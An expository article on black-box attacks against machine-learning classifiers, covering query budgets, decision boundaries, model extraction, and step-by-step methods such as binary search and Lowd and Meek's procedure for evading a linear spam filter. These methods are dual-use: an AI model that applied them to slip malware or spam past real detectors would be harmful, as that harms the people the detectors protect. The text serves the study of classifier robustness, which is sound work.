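# Why a classifier's decision boundary cannot be mapped by brute-force queries, and what a query budget allows an attacker

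## Queries, answers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are malware detectors, which label a program file benign or malicious. Most classifiers today are built with machine learning. A developer collects examples with known labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's labels match the known ones as often as possible. Many companies keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, so a customer sends an input and receives an answer.

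An attacker can query the model just as a customer does. Some want a free copy of the model, while others only want one malicious file to pass as benign. Attacks on classifiers are older than today's neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that by 2004 researchers had shown how to fool the linear classifiers in spam filters.

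*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) called the attacked classifier an oracle, by analogy with cryptography, because the attacker could only submit inputs and read the labels. A query is one input sent to the oracle, together with the answer it returns. Each query uses some of the attacker's resources and gives the defender a chance to notice, so attackers work within a query budget, the largest number of queries they may make. Some authors state the budget per attacked input and others state it in total, and the difference is large. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) allowed 25,000 queries per image, so an attacker who wanted a thousand altered images could make up to 25 million queries.

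The running example is an invented service that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including cats, dogs and trucks. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the number of values in one input, called the input dimension or d, is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Each value is one of 256 whole numbers, from 0 to 255. The photographs have the same format as those in CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 labelled images on which researchers test many attacks, so published query counts for CIFAR-10 give a fair first guess at how many queries an attack on the service would need. At 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for the ImageNet collection, d is 150,528.

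### The boundary

Suppose a classifier sorts leaves into species from two measurements, length and width, so d = 2. Every possible leaf is a point on a sheet of paper, and the classifier colours the whole sheet, one colour per species. A colour may fill one region or several separate patches. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes, which are the lines where two colours meet. The attacker starts with a blank sheet, and each query reveals the colour of one point.

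The image service works the same way, but its inputs have 3,072 dimensions and its boundary is a surface of 3,071 dimensions. An attacker cannot query every point because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the dimension d.

Chen and colleagues define the boundary using the classifier's internal scores. For an input x, the classifier computes a score F_c(x) for each class c, and the label is the class with the highest score. Suppose the service labels a starting image "cat". For any altered image x', let S(x') be the highest score among the other nine classes minus the score for "cat". S is negative as long as the label remains "cat" and positive once the label has changed. The boundary around the cat region is the set of points where S is zero.

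### What the oracle returns

An attacker with label-only access sees only the predicted class, and so learns the sign of S, as defined above, but not its size. Far inside the cat region, every small alteration returns "cat", so the attacker cannot tell helpful alterations from useless ones. Small alterations produce different answers only near the boundary.

With score access the oracle also returns a confidence value for one or more classes. An attacker who sees all ten scores can compute S itself, and can tell after two queries whether an alteration brought the image closer to losing its label, even when the label stayed the same. There are degrees of this. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list them in rising order:

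- the label alone
- the label with its own score
- the scores of the k highest classes
- the scores of all classes
- the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the model computes its scores

An attacker with white-box access also knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate directly how each of the 3,072 values affects S. The attacker can run a private copy of the model and find an attack without querying the oracle.

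An attacker may have no query access at all. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of someone who writes malware to get past a victim's detector but cannot test anything on that detector first. It also describes the opposite case, in which the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave. The parameters stay hidden, but the attacker can query the model as often as the machine allows.

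More access can never raise the number of queries an attacker needs, since the attacker can ignore the extra information, but published attacks do not always use that information well. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a strong random-search method that uses full scores, to an oracle that reveals only the top class and its score. With a limit of 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the best earlier attack for that setting but still mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label. Anyone estimating how many queries an attack on a service with partial scores needs should therefore also check the figures for label-only attacks and use the lower number.

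The names for these settings vary. "Hard-label" and "decision-based" both mean label-only access, and "black-box" covers any access without inside knowledge of the model. "Transfer attack" has two meanings, only the first of which implies a query count of zero. In the survey by Suya and colleagues, it means an attack without interactive queries. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, use "transfer based" for an attacker who queries the oracle to label training data for their own model.

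### Small changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. A photograph might still look like a cat to people, but the service returns "truck". Authors differ on whether "mislabels" means that the new label differs from the true class or from the label the classifier gave before the change. The two definitions agree if the attacker starts from images the classifier labels correctly, as is usual in experiments.

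The usual measures of how slightly an image has changed are norms, which assign a length to the change. Each of the d pixel values is first divided by 255, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to these values. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. The perturbation size is the length of the change under a stated norm.

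The choice of norm decides which changes count as small, as three alterations to a photograph on the image service show:

| Change to the 3,072 values | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 1 level | 12.0 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Every value shifts by 8 levels | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| A patch of 4 by 4 pixels shifts by 64 levels, the rest stays | 12.0 | 1.74 | 0.251 |

In the l1 norm, the visible patch is no larger than a one-level shift across the whole image, which no human viewer would notice. In the l2 norm, it is the same size as the eight-level shift, and in the l-infinity norm it is far larger than either shift.

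A success rate or query count means little without the norm and limit used, because limits under different norms are not interchangeable, even within one study. Acharya and colleagues attacked models that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The images are greyscale and measure 40 by 50 pixels, so d = 2,000. They allowed changes of up to 16/255 under l-infinity, 2 under l2 and 20 under l1. An attacker who uses the whole l-infinity allowance on every pixel makes a change with an l2 length of 2.8 and an l1 length of 125, which exceeds both other limits.

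An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model trained for the same task, even if the two have different architectures. This property, called transferability, saves attackers many queries and is the main option for an attacker with no query access. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers that attribute it to decision boundaries that partly coincide. According to Suya and colleagues, a transfer succeeds to the extent that the two models have similar boundaries near the input.

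### Three goals

Extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters through queries. Its most ambitious goal is what Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, in which the copy must give the same answer as the oracle on every possible input. For the image service, that includes images of pure static that no customer would send. No attacker can recover the exact parameters from answers alone, because different parameters can produce the same function. In a network of ReLU neurons, a common type that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling everything that flows into a neuron and halving everything that flows out changes no answer.

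A more modest attacker wants a substitute model, trained on the oracle's answers, that is good enough to attack. The attacker uses white-box access to the substitute to make adversarial examples and relies on transferability. The relevant measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the substitute and the oracle give the same label. The inputs come from a chosen distribution, such as ordinary or slightly altered photographs. Jagielski and colleagues judge high fidelity to be much easier to reach than functional equivalence because natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all images.

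*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes fidelity, the share of inputs on which a copy gives the same answer as the target model, from accuracy, the share that a model labels correctly. Jagielski and colleagues trained a target model on CIFAR-10 that labeled 95.75% of test images correctly. A copy that labeled every test image correctly would be the better classifier, but its fidelity would be only 95.75%. That copy would suit a thief who wants a working product. An attacker looking for the target's weaknesses may be more interested in the other 4.25% of images, where the copy fails to reproduce the target's errors.

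We can compare the aims by plotting some real leaves as dots on the sheet of paper, a few of them on the wrong side of the oracle's line. A functionally equivalent copy has the same line everywhere, including the empty corners. A copy with perfect fidelity on the leaves puts each dot on the same side as the oracle does, mistakes included, but its line can differ in the empty areas. A perfectly accurate model puts every dot on its correct side, so it disagrees with the oracle wherever the oracle is wrong about a leaf.

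A far less ambitious attacker wants only one misclassified input near a given image, and so needs to find a single point just across the boundary rather than model the whole boundary. Formally, the task is to find the image x' with the smallest perturbation for which S(x') is positive. Any wrong label will do in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label chosen in advance ("truck", say), which usually takes more queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per example. No comparable figure holds for copying the whole function, so a claim that somebody can "attack the model with 1,000 queries" is hard to interpret until the goal is clear.

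### Finding a crossing between two inputs

Even a label-only attacker can locate a point on the boundary with few queries, by binary search. Let x be a photograph that the service labels "cat" and y one that it labels "truck". For any t between 0 and 1, the mixture x + t(y − x) is also an image, a blend of the two. The label is "cat" at t = 0 and "truck" at t = 1, so it changes at least once in between.

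The attacker queries the midpoint, t = 1/2. If the answer is "cat", a change of label lies between 1/2 and 1. If the answer is anything else, including a third class, a change lies between 0 and 1/2. The attacker keeps that half, queries its midpoint, and repeats the process. Each query halves the interval, so after n queries its length is 1/2^n of the original segment. Since 2^20 = 1,048,576, twenty queries locate a crossing to within about a millionth of the distance between the two photographs.

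Twenty queries are enough to locate a boundary between x and y as precisely as the image service allows. The service accepts only whole levels, and each of the 3,072 values changes by at most 255 levels between x and y, so the segment contains at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps from one acceptable image to the next, fewer than 2^20. An attacker who lists those images in order and repeatedly queries the middle of the remaining range will find two neighbouring images with different labels within twenty queries.

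The number of queries needed to locate the boundary along a segment grows slowly with the input dimension, d. When HopSkipJumpAttack measures distance by l2, it stops searching once the remaining interval is shorter than d^(−3/2) of the segment, a rule that *PopSkipJump* (2021) also gives. This takes 18 queries for d = 3,072 and 26 for an ImageNet photograph, which has 49 times as many values.

The search assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same input. A single stray answer sends the attacker into the wrong half of the interval. Some classifiers do answer partly at random, and PopSkipJump was designed for them. If the segment crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing and does not reveal the others. It also never lands exactly on the boundary, as Chen and colleagues point out, so their attack keeps the misclassified end of the last interval.

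The twenty queries find only one point on a 3,071-dimensional boundary, and that point is usually not a good adversarial example. It is where the line towards y leaves the cat region, and the image there may be a cat with a plainly visible truck over it. The boundary may be much closer to the original cat image in another direction.

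## Why an attacker cannot query every input

There are too many possible inputs for an attacker to map the whole decision boundary by querying every one. If the attacker could send the oracle every input and record every answer, the resulting lookup table would agree with the oracle everywhere. It would therefore be a functionally equivalent copy, and the attacker could look up adversarial examples in it without another query.

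### Counting the inputs

Papernot and colleagues gave the counting argument when explaining why their attack had to choose its queries carefully. Suppose an input has M components (M is the same as the input dimension d) and each component takes one of K values. Each of the K values for the first component can be paired with K values for the second, giving K² combinations. Across all M components, there are K^M possible inputs.

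An attacker can query every possible input to the leaf classifier, which takes only two measurements. If each measurement has 256 levels, there are 256² = 65,536 possible inputs, and at a thousand queries a second the attacker finishes in about a minute. Each additional measurement multiplies the time by 256, so a third brings it to nearly five hours and a fourth to about fifty days.

Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers for two kinds of image. One was the handwritten digits of MNIST, a public collection of greyscale images measuring 28 by 28 pixels, and the other was colour photographs of traffic signs in the same 32 by 32 format as the image service. Their formula gives these counts:

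| Input | d | Values per component | Possible inputs, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf with two measurements | 2 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Digit in pure black and white | 784 | 2 | 10^236 |
| Digit in greyscale | 784 | 256 | 10^1,888 |
| Photograph on the image service | 3,072 | 256 | 10^7,398 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 256 | 10^362,507 |

An attacker who had sent a billion queries a second since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, would have made about 4 × 10^26 queries. That is enough to try every combination of eleven values, which is less than four pixels, but each input to the image service has 3,072 values. A connection a million times faster would add only two more values. No finite list of queries can cover every value of an input that varies continuously, such as a voltage or an exact length.

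### Smaller searches

An attacker might settle for less than a complete table, most obviously by querying a coarser grid with fewer levels per value. The coarsest useful grid has two levels. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses this grid to illustrate the difficulty of high dimensions, since measuring a function only at the corners of a d-dimensional cube takes 2^d measurements. For the image service, that is about 10^925 queries.

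A coarse grid also leaves gaps, and the boundary can run through a gap without changing any of the answers. To ensure that every photograph has a queried image within 8 levels of it in every value, the attacker needs 16 levels per value, or 16^3,072 (about 10^3,699) queries. This grid guarantees a queried image within an l2 distance of 1.74, the length of the eight-level shift in the earlier table. A more efficient arrangement of points could achieve the same guarantee with fewer queries, but it would still need at least about 10^2,727, because a ball of radius 1.74 in 3,072 dimensions has a volume of about 10^−2,727, while the space of all images has volume 1.

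Shrinking the picture works better. A mosaic of 4 by 4 coloured tiles with two levels per colour has only 48 binary values, so an attacker making a billion queries a second could try all 2^48 mosaics in about three days. The attacker would then know how the service labels these mosaics, but not how it labels the images people send it.

Even the inputs near a single image are too numerous to query, though an attacker could limit the search to them because adversarial examples are by definition close to their originals. If each value can move up or down by at most 8 levels, it has 17 possibilities, and a greyscale digit has 17^784, or about 10^965, close neighbours. (Pixels that are already pure black or white can move in only one direction, but even if every pixel were like that, 9^784, or about 10^748, neighbours would remain.) A photograph on the image service has about 10^3,780 neighbours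 within 8 levels, and about 10^1,466 within a single level, a change no viewer could see.

The search becomes feasible only if the attacker changes very few values. Altering any one of the 3,072 values gives 783,360 possible images, which is a realistic number of queries. Altering any two gives about 3 × 10^11, and altering any ten gives about 10^52.

The attacker might also ignore the interior of each region and cover just the boundary. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes one such method, which Castro and Nowak proposed in 2007. It assumes that the boundary is like a landscape, with exactly one height above each point of the ground. The learner divides the ground into cells, searches along a vertical line in each cell to find the boundary's height there, and relies on the boundary's smoothness to fill in the rest of the cell. The leaf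 classifier's sheet has 256 vertical lines, and a binary search along each takes 8 queries, so the attacker needs 2,048 queries instead of 65,536.

On the image service, a binary search along one dimension leaves the other 3,071 dimensions to cover. Each search takes 8 queries instead of 256, so the total falls by a factor of 32, from about 10^7,398 to about 10^7,397. Dividing the other dimensions into coarser cells lowers the exponent, just as a coarser grid does, but even two cells per dimension require 2^3,071 line searches.

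Castro and Nowak's learner chooses each query in light of earlier answers, but *Nonparametric adaptive active learning under local smoothness condition* (2021) proves that this does not, in general, remove the exponential growth in queries. The theorem covers learners that choose their own queries and receive noisy labels, and it concerns excess risk, the amount by which a learner's error rate exceeds the best achievable. For the hardest problems in the class, the excess risk after n queries shrinks no faster than n^(−α(β+1)/(2α + d − αβ)), apart from constant factors, where α describes how smooth the label probabilities are and β how rare ambiguous inputs are. With α = β = 1 the exponent is −2/(d+1), so halving the excess risk multiplies the number of queries by 2^((d+1)/2). That factor is 2.8 for the leaf classifier and more than 10^462 for the image service. The result concerns the worst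 problem that satisfies the smoothness conditions, and a particular trained classifier may be far easier to learn.

### Querying at random

A systematic search would take too many queries, so an attacker could instead query a random sample and train a substitute model on the target classifier's labels to predict the rest. Papernot and colleagues tried this with Gaussian noise, drawing the values of each query from a bell curve, but the substitutes failed to learn. They explained that noise probably does not represent the inputs the target classifier was built for. They then used a method that starts from a few realistic images and creates new queries by changing them in directions to which the substitute is sensitive.

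Noise queries can still sometimes be enough to copy a classifier. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, queried an MNIST classifier with 600,000 images of black and white static and trained a copy on the answers. The copy labelled 95.93% of real digits correctly, compared with 99.03% for the original. Their attacker had the advantage over that of Papernot and colleagues of seeing the scores for all ten classes and knowing the target's architecture. The same method did worse on other sets of 28 by 28 images, reaching 81.18% on Japanese characters and 75.31% on photographs of clothing. On notMNIST, a set of letters, the copy scored 10.47%, about the same as guessing among ten classes, while the original scored 88.62%.

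The copy's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of noise. In a smaller trial on MNIST with 60,000 queries, pixel values drawn uniformly between black and white produced a copy with 11.72% accuracy, and Gaussian noise produced one with 68.79%. Noise in which neighbouring pixels tend to match, as they do in real pictures, produced one with 98.02%. So the failure that Papernot and colleagues saw, using only labels and unstructured noise, does not hold in general.

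Roberts and colleagues also found that the clothing classifier labeled only 12 of the 600,000 static images "sneaker." An attacker with label-only access would have had to learn which images the classifier labels as sneakers from those 12 examples. Such scarcity cannot fully explain why copying fails, though, because the rarest class on notMNIST came up 3,950 times and the copy still failed.

### Why a random step rarely crosses the boundary

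Random queries also work poorly when the attacker starts from a real photograph x and looks for a nearby input that the classifier mislabels. Suppose the boundary is flat near x. Let r0 be the l2 distance from x to the boundary, and let n be the unit vector pointing from x toward the nearest point on it.

The attacker takes a step of length r in a random direction u, where u, like n, has length 1. Only the part of the step along n brings the image closer to the boundary, and that part has length r(u·n). The step crosses the boundary if r(u·n) is greater than r0, that is, if u·n is greater than r0/r.

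How large is u·n likely to be? The axes can be turned so that n is the first of them, and then u·n is simply the first coordinate of u. The squares of all d coordinates of u add up to 1. A random direction favours none of them, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. For the image service that is 0.018. Nearly all of a random step runs parallel to the boundary. When d is large, u·n follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d very closely, so

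P(the step crosses) ≈ 1 − Φ(r0√d / r),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula gives these chances per query:

| Length of the step | d = 784 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 r0 | 0.003 | 1.5 × 10^−8 | below 10^−300 |
| 20 r0 | 0.08 | 0.003 | below 10^−80 |
| 50 r0 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 4 × 10^−15 |
| 100 r0 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 5 × 10^−5 |

On the image service, an attacker whose steps are ten times as long as necessary should expect to make about 67 million queries to cross the boundary once. With steps twenty times as long as necessary, the expected number is about 360. An attacker who knew n would need only one step, slightly longer than r0.

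Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the boundary is typically about √d times as far away along a random direction as along the direction in which it is closest. For an ImageNet photograph, the factor is close to 400. The result holds for flat boundaries, and for curved ones if the curvature is small enough relative to r0. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same √d factor for linear classifiers with random weights.

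Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who picks m random directions and finds the best combination of them, and showed that the necessary step is then about √(d/m) times r0. They tested this on four image networks, with m between a hundredth and a quarter of d, and the measured distances averaged within 10% of the prediction. For the image service, an attacker using 31 random directions (a hundredth of d) would need a step of about ten times r0. This helps an attacker who can search those directions efficiently, but trying every combination of 17 positions along each direction would take 17^31, or about 10^38, queries.

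The formula can also be used to calculate the distance to the boundary from the share of random steps that cross it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives an example with d = 3,072. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 levels, changes an image by an l2 distance of about 5.54. If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of such noisy images, the boundary must be about 0.23 from the original image, which is roughly the distance produced by shifting every value by one level. In the paper's tests on real networks, most test images lay close to this prediction.

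Other measurements agree less well. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that if a flat boundary lies at distance r0 from x, a random point in a ball of radius r around x falls beyond it with probability at most ½(1 − r0²/r²)^(d/2). For CIFAR-10 images and a radius of ten times r0, that is at most one in ten million. They also trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, used a white-box method to find a small adversarial change for each image, and tried 2,000 random changes per image inside a larger ball. When the ball's radius was twice the length of the adversarial change, at least one random change fooled the network on 0.17% of the vulnerable test images. This rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times.

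If the adversarial changes had been the shortest possible and the boundaries flat, 2,000 tries at ten times the length should have succeeded on about one image in thirty thousand. A modest error in r0 would explain much of the gap, because the chance of a crossing depends steeply on it. If the true boundary was about 37% closer than the white-box method had found, the formula predicts a success rate of around 40%. Curved boundaries may account for some of the rest. On Fashion-MNIST, the clothing photographs with d = 784, the formula's prediction is instead too high. It predicts success on nearly every image at ten times the length, but Sutton and colleagues measured 57%. The formula therefore predicts the exact number of queries poorly, but the effect of dimension is still clear. On two ImageNet networks, 2,000 random changes at ten times the adversarial length succeeded on only 2.5% and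 1.4% of vulnerable images.

High dimension alone does not protect a classifier against random steps either. *PixelDefend* (2017) reports a network that labelled 92.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and still 87.3% after random changes of up to 8 levels. The paper also describes a modified version that estimates how natural an image looks and gives a random label to anything too unlikely. By the paper's estimate, this version would still label about 90.6% of the ordinary test images correctly but only 11.0% of the noisy ones, because almost any random step would change its answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that for most neural networks the boundary lies far from typical images in most random cross-sections, but this is an observation about the networks people have trained, and high dimension does not guarantee it.

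### A classifier that does require an exponential search

The searches so far have needed many queries because the attacker used an inefficient method, but for some classifiers every method needs many queries. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter while changing it as little as possible. Each message has n features that are either present or absent, such as a certain word. The spammer can query the filter at will and starts with one message that it blocks and one that it accepts.

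Now suppose the filter accepts exactly two of the 2^n possible messages. The spammer already has one, but it makes a poor sales pitch, and the other is much closer to the message the spammer would like to send. The filter blocks everything else, and each blocked query rules out only the message it tested. After q queries, the spammer's chance of having found the better message is about q/2^n. Lowd and Meek note that only a lucky guess or an exponential brute-force search can find it. With 50 features, the spammer would need more than 500 trillion queries on average.

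A formula that checks a message against two stored patterns grows only in proportion to n, so the difficulty does not come from the filter's size. The second message is hard to find because, like a password, it has no pattern connecting it to other messages. However, a filter that accepts only two messages is useless to anyone receiving mail. Lowd and Meek also describe classes of formula that an attacker can learn with few queries. For example, n queries are enough if the filter only checks whether certain features have certain values.

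### What the count of inputs leaves out

K^M depends only on the format of the input. A program that labels every photograph "cat" accepts the same 10^7,398 images as the best neural network. So does a program that checks the brightness of one pixel, and an attacker who knew which pixel could find its threshold with eight queries. The count proves that no one can build the full lookup table, but it doesn't prove that any classifier is secure, because an attacker who can guess what kind of rule the oracle follows does not need the table. Roberts and colleagues copied an MNIST classifier using 600,000 queries, out of about 10^236 possible black and white images.

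Real classifiers have plenty of this sort of structure, partly because real data do. Photographs differ in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the smallest number of variables that can describe it. If photographs have a small intrinsic dimension, d is the wrong number to put in the exponent.

Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid, so they could infer the dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows. They tested the method on artificial images from a generator with ten adjustable inputs and got estimates near ten. Their estimates for real datasets were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet,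 depending on how many neighbours they included.

At these intrinsic dimensions, an attacker could query every point on a coarse grid. A grid with two levels per dimension has 8,192 points in 13 dimensions and 67 million in 26, which would take under a day at a thousand queries a second. But the number of queries still grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten levels per dimension, the grid takes 10^13 queries in 13 dimensions and 10^26 in 26, and the larger number is again out of reach. Pope and colleagues cite earlier theory in which the number of samples needed to learn a well-behaved boundary grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension and does not depend on d.

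Their experiments fit that theory. They trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures. With the picture size fixed, raising the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 meant the networks needed more examples to reach a given accuracy. Enlarging the pictures from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels, with the intrinsic dimension fixed, hardly changed the number of examples needed. A substitute model learns from labelled examples in the same way. The objection is therefore sound for an attacker who wants high fidelity on ordinary photographs, because the number of pixels has very little bearing on how many queries the copy will take.

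It is weaker for the other goals. The attacker needs real photographs, or a generator that produces them, to stay within those 13 to 26 dimensions. A functionally equivalent copy must also match the oracle on static, and adversarial examples mostly lie outside the natural images. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) restricted an attack on a controlled visual task to the kind of inputs the task produces, which removed 90% of the adversarial errors. An attacker who had mapped the oracle's answers only on natural images would have missed most of its adversarial errors.

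Adversarial changes have their own structure, however. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first treats the classifier as linear near the photograph. The effect of each of the 3,072 values on each of the ten scores then fits in a table with ten rows. The shortest change that alters the label is a multiple of the difference between two of those rows, so it lies in a space of at most ten dimensions. The attacker cannot limit the search to that space, because the table is hidden and changes from one photograph to the next. Liu and colleagues instead estimated a shared set of promising directions from a different model and a separate collection of images. When they confined HopSkipJumpAttack to those directions against an ImageNet classifier, the median l2 length of its adversarial changes fell from 1.63 to 1.07.

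## The fewest queries that could suffice

Exhaustive search is only one method, and we cannot infer from the number of queries it uses how many a better method would need. The query complexity of a goal is the number of queries the best possible method needs to reach it. A proof that this number is large has to cover every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Known proofs show that the number of queries needed depends heavily on the attacker's goal. For some classifiers, any method of copying the decision boundary needs exponentially many queries in √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, but an attacker can find a nearly optimal input on the other side of the same boundary with about a dozen queries per dimension.

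### How much an answer can reveal

Suppose an oracle with C classes returns only the label and always gives the same answer to the same input. Each query has C possible answers, so q queries can produce at most C^q different sequences of answers, even if the attacker chooses each query based on the earlier answers. The attacker cannot tell apart two classifiers that produce the same sequence, so q queries can distinguish at most C^q classifiers. Identifying one of N candidates with certainty therefore takes at least log N / log C queries.

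An attacker who knows nothing about the image service has to allow for every possible assignment of ten labels to 256^3,072 photographs. There are 10^(256^3,072) such assignments, so the bound is 256^3,072 queries, the same number that exhaustive search requires. Any knowledge of the classifier shortens the list of candidates. Suppose the attacker knows that the service runs a network of a certain architecture with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits. The parameters have 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and a label carries at most log2 10, or 3.32, bits, so the bound is at most about 9.6 million queries. If the service returns ten scores of 32 bits each, the bound drops to at most 100,000 queries.

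An attacker may need far more queries than this bound. The spam filter that accepts only two of 2^n messages has about 2^n variants, so the bound is n queries, but the spammer needs exponentially many because almost every answer is "blocked". A label carries its full 3.32 bits only if all ten labels were equally likely beforehand. Binary search is efficient because its two answers are equally likely, so each one rules out half of the remaining interval.

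### Copying a convex region

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, proved that even convex regions are hard to map, although they have no holes, dents or separate patches.

The learner can ask whether any chosen point lies inside the region, just as an attacker can query a two-class classifier that returns only labels. It can also draw random points from inside the region. It must output a region that gets less than a fraction ε of the volume wrong. For ε between 8/d and 1/8, any method that succeeds more than half the time on the hardest regions needs at least 2^(Ω(√(d/ε))) queries, where Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of".

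The proof starts from a shape that in three dimensions is an octahedron, with eight faces. Each face can have a pyramid on it or not, and if the pyramids are low enough, the solid is convex whichever faces have one. That gives 2^8 = 256 solids. In n dimensions the shape has 2^n faces, which gives 2^(2^n) solids. A query reveals something only if it falls inside the space for a pyramid, and then it reveals only whether that pyramid is there.

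Together, the pyramids have only 1/(n − 1) of the volume of the central shape, so a learner could ignore them and still be nearly right. To make the errors add up, Goyal and Rademacher split the d coordinates into k groups of n and use a separate solid for each group. A point is inside the combined region only if it is inside all k solids. They also use an error-correcting code to select solids that differ in many pyramids. Any two of the combined regions then differ in more than 1 − e^(−k/16n) of their volume. For this to exceed a few times ε, k must be roughly proportional to εn, and because kn = d, n is roughly proportional to √(d/ε). Counting the possible records, as above, then gives a bound of about 2^n/n queries.

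Later authors often quote the result loosely. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a query complexity exponential in the dimension, but the exponent grows with √(d/ε), not with d. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, √(d/ε) is 175, so if the unknown multiple were 1, the bound would be about 6 × 10^52 queries, compared with 10^925 for 2^d. Neither number is feasible against the image service, but the difference matters for smaller inputs. With d = 100 and the same ε and multiple, the bound would be about 2^32, or four billion queries, while 2^d would be about 10^30. For learners that make no random choices, Goyal and Rademacher cite earlier work that does imply a bound exponential in d.

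The theorem does not apply to a neural network of ordinary size, because such a network cannot represent every one of these regions. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires n above 100. Each solid then has more than 10^30 places for a pyramid, and a network with a few million parameters cannot store that many independent choices. The theorem does rule out any copying method that uses few queries and relies on convexity alone. It does not determine how many queries it takes to copy a network of known size, and attackers have recovered the parameters of some ReLU networks.

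### Evading a linear filter

The spammer studied by Lowd and Meek needs only a low-cost message that gets past the filter, not a copy of the filter. A message's cost depends on how it differs from the spammer's ideal message, which the filter blocks. It is the sum of the sizes of the changes to each feature, each multiplied by a weight for that feature. If all the weights are 1, the cost is the l1 norm of the change.

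A linear filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the sum is above a threshold. If the features vary continuously, the spammer can estimate all the weights in three stages.

1. The spammer takes a blocked message and an accepted one, and changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the accepted one. At some point the answer must change. The messages just before and just after that point differ in a single feature, and Lowd and Meek call them a sign witness, because they reveal whether that feature's weight is positive or negative. This stage takes at most one query per feature. (A binary search along the same sequence would take only 12 queries for 3,072 features.)
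2. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes none of the filter's answers, so the spammer can set the size of the witness feature's weight to 1. A binary search on this feature finds a message that the filter only just accepts. Moving the feature by one more unit puts the message a known distance inside the accepted side.
3. From there, the spammer changes each of the other features in turn until the filter blocks the message. If a feature has to move by four units, its weight is a quarter of the witness feature's. The spammer doubles the change until the answer flips and then narrows it down by binary search. If even a very large change in either direction makes no difference, the spammer treats the weight as zero.

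The lowest-cost way to cross the boundary is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, since changing any other feature moves the sum less for the same cost. One more line search, starting from the ideal message, finds how far to change it. Lowd and Meek proved that this method comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible cost, for any ε above zero, and that the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

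In this case the spammer also ends up with a close copy of the filter. A flat boundary in d dimensions is fully described by d weights and a threshold, so copying it takes few queries. On the image service, a single pixel value can move by at most 255 levels, which may not be enough to change the label even if the classifier is linear. The attacker would then have to change several values, starting with those with the largest weights.

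The number of queries needed to copy a linear classifier depends on whether the attacker can make up inputs. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) compares a learner that can ask for the label of any point with one that can ask only about points drawn from a given distribution. The first learner can use about d log(1/ε) labels to build a copy that disagrees with the original on a share ε of inputs, whatever the distribution. For inputs with d = 3,072 dimensions and 1% disagreement, that is about 20,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

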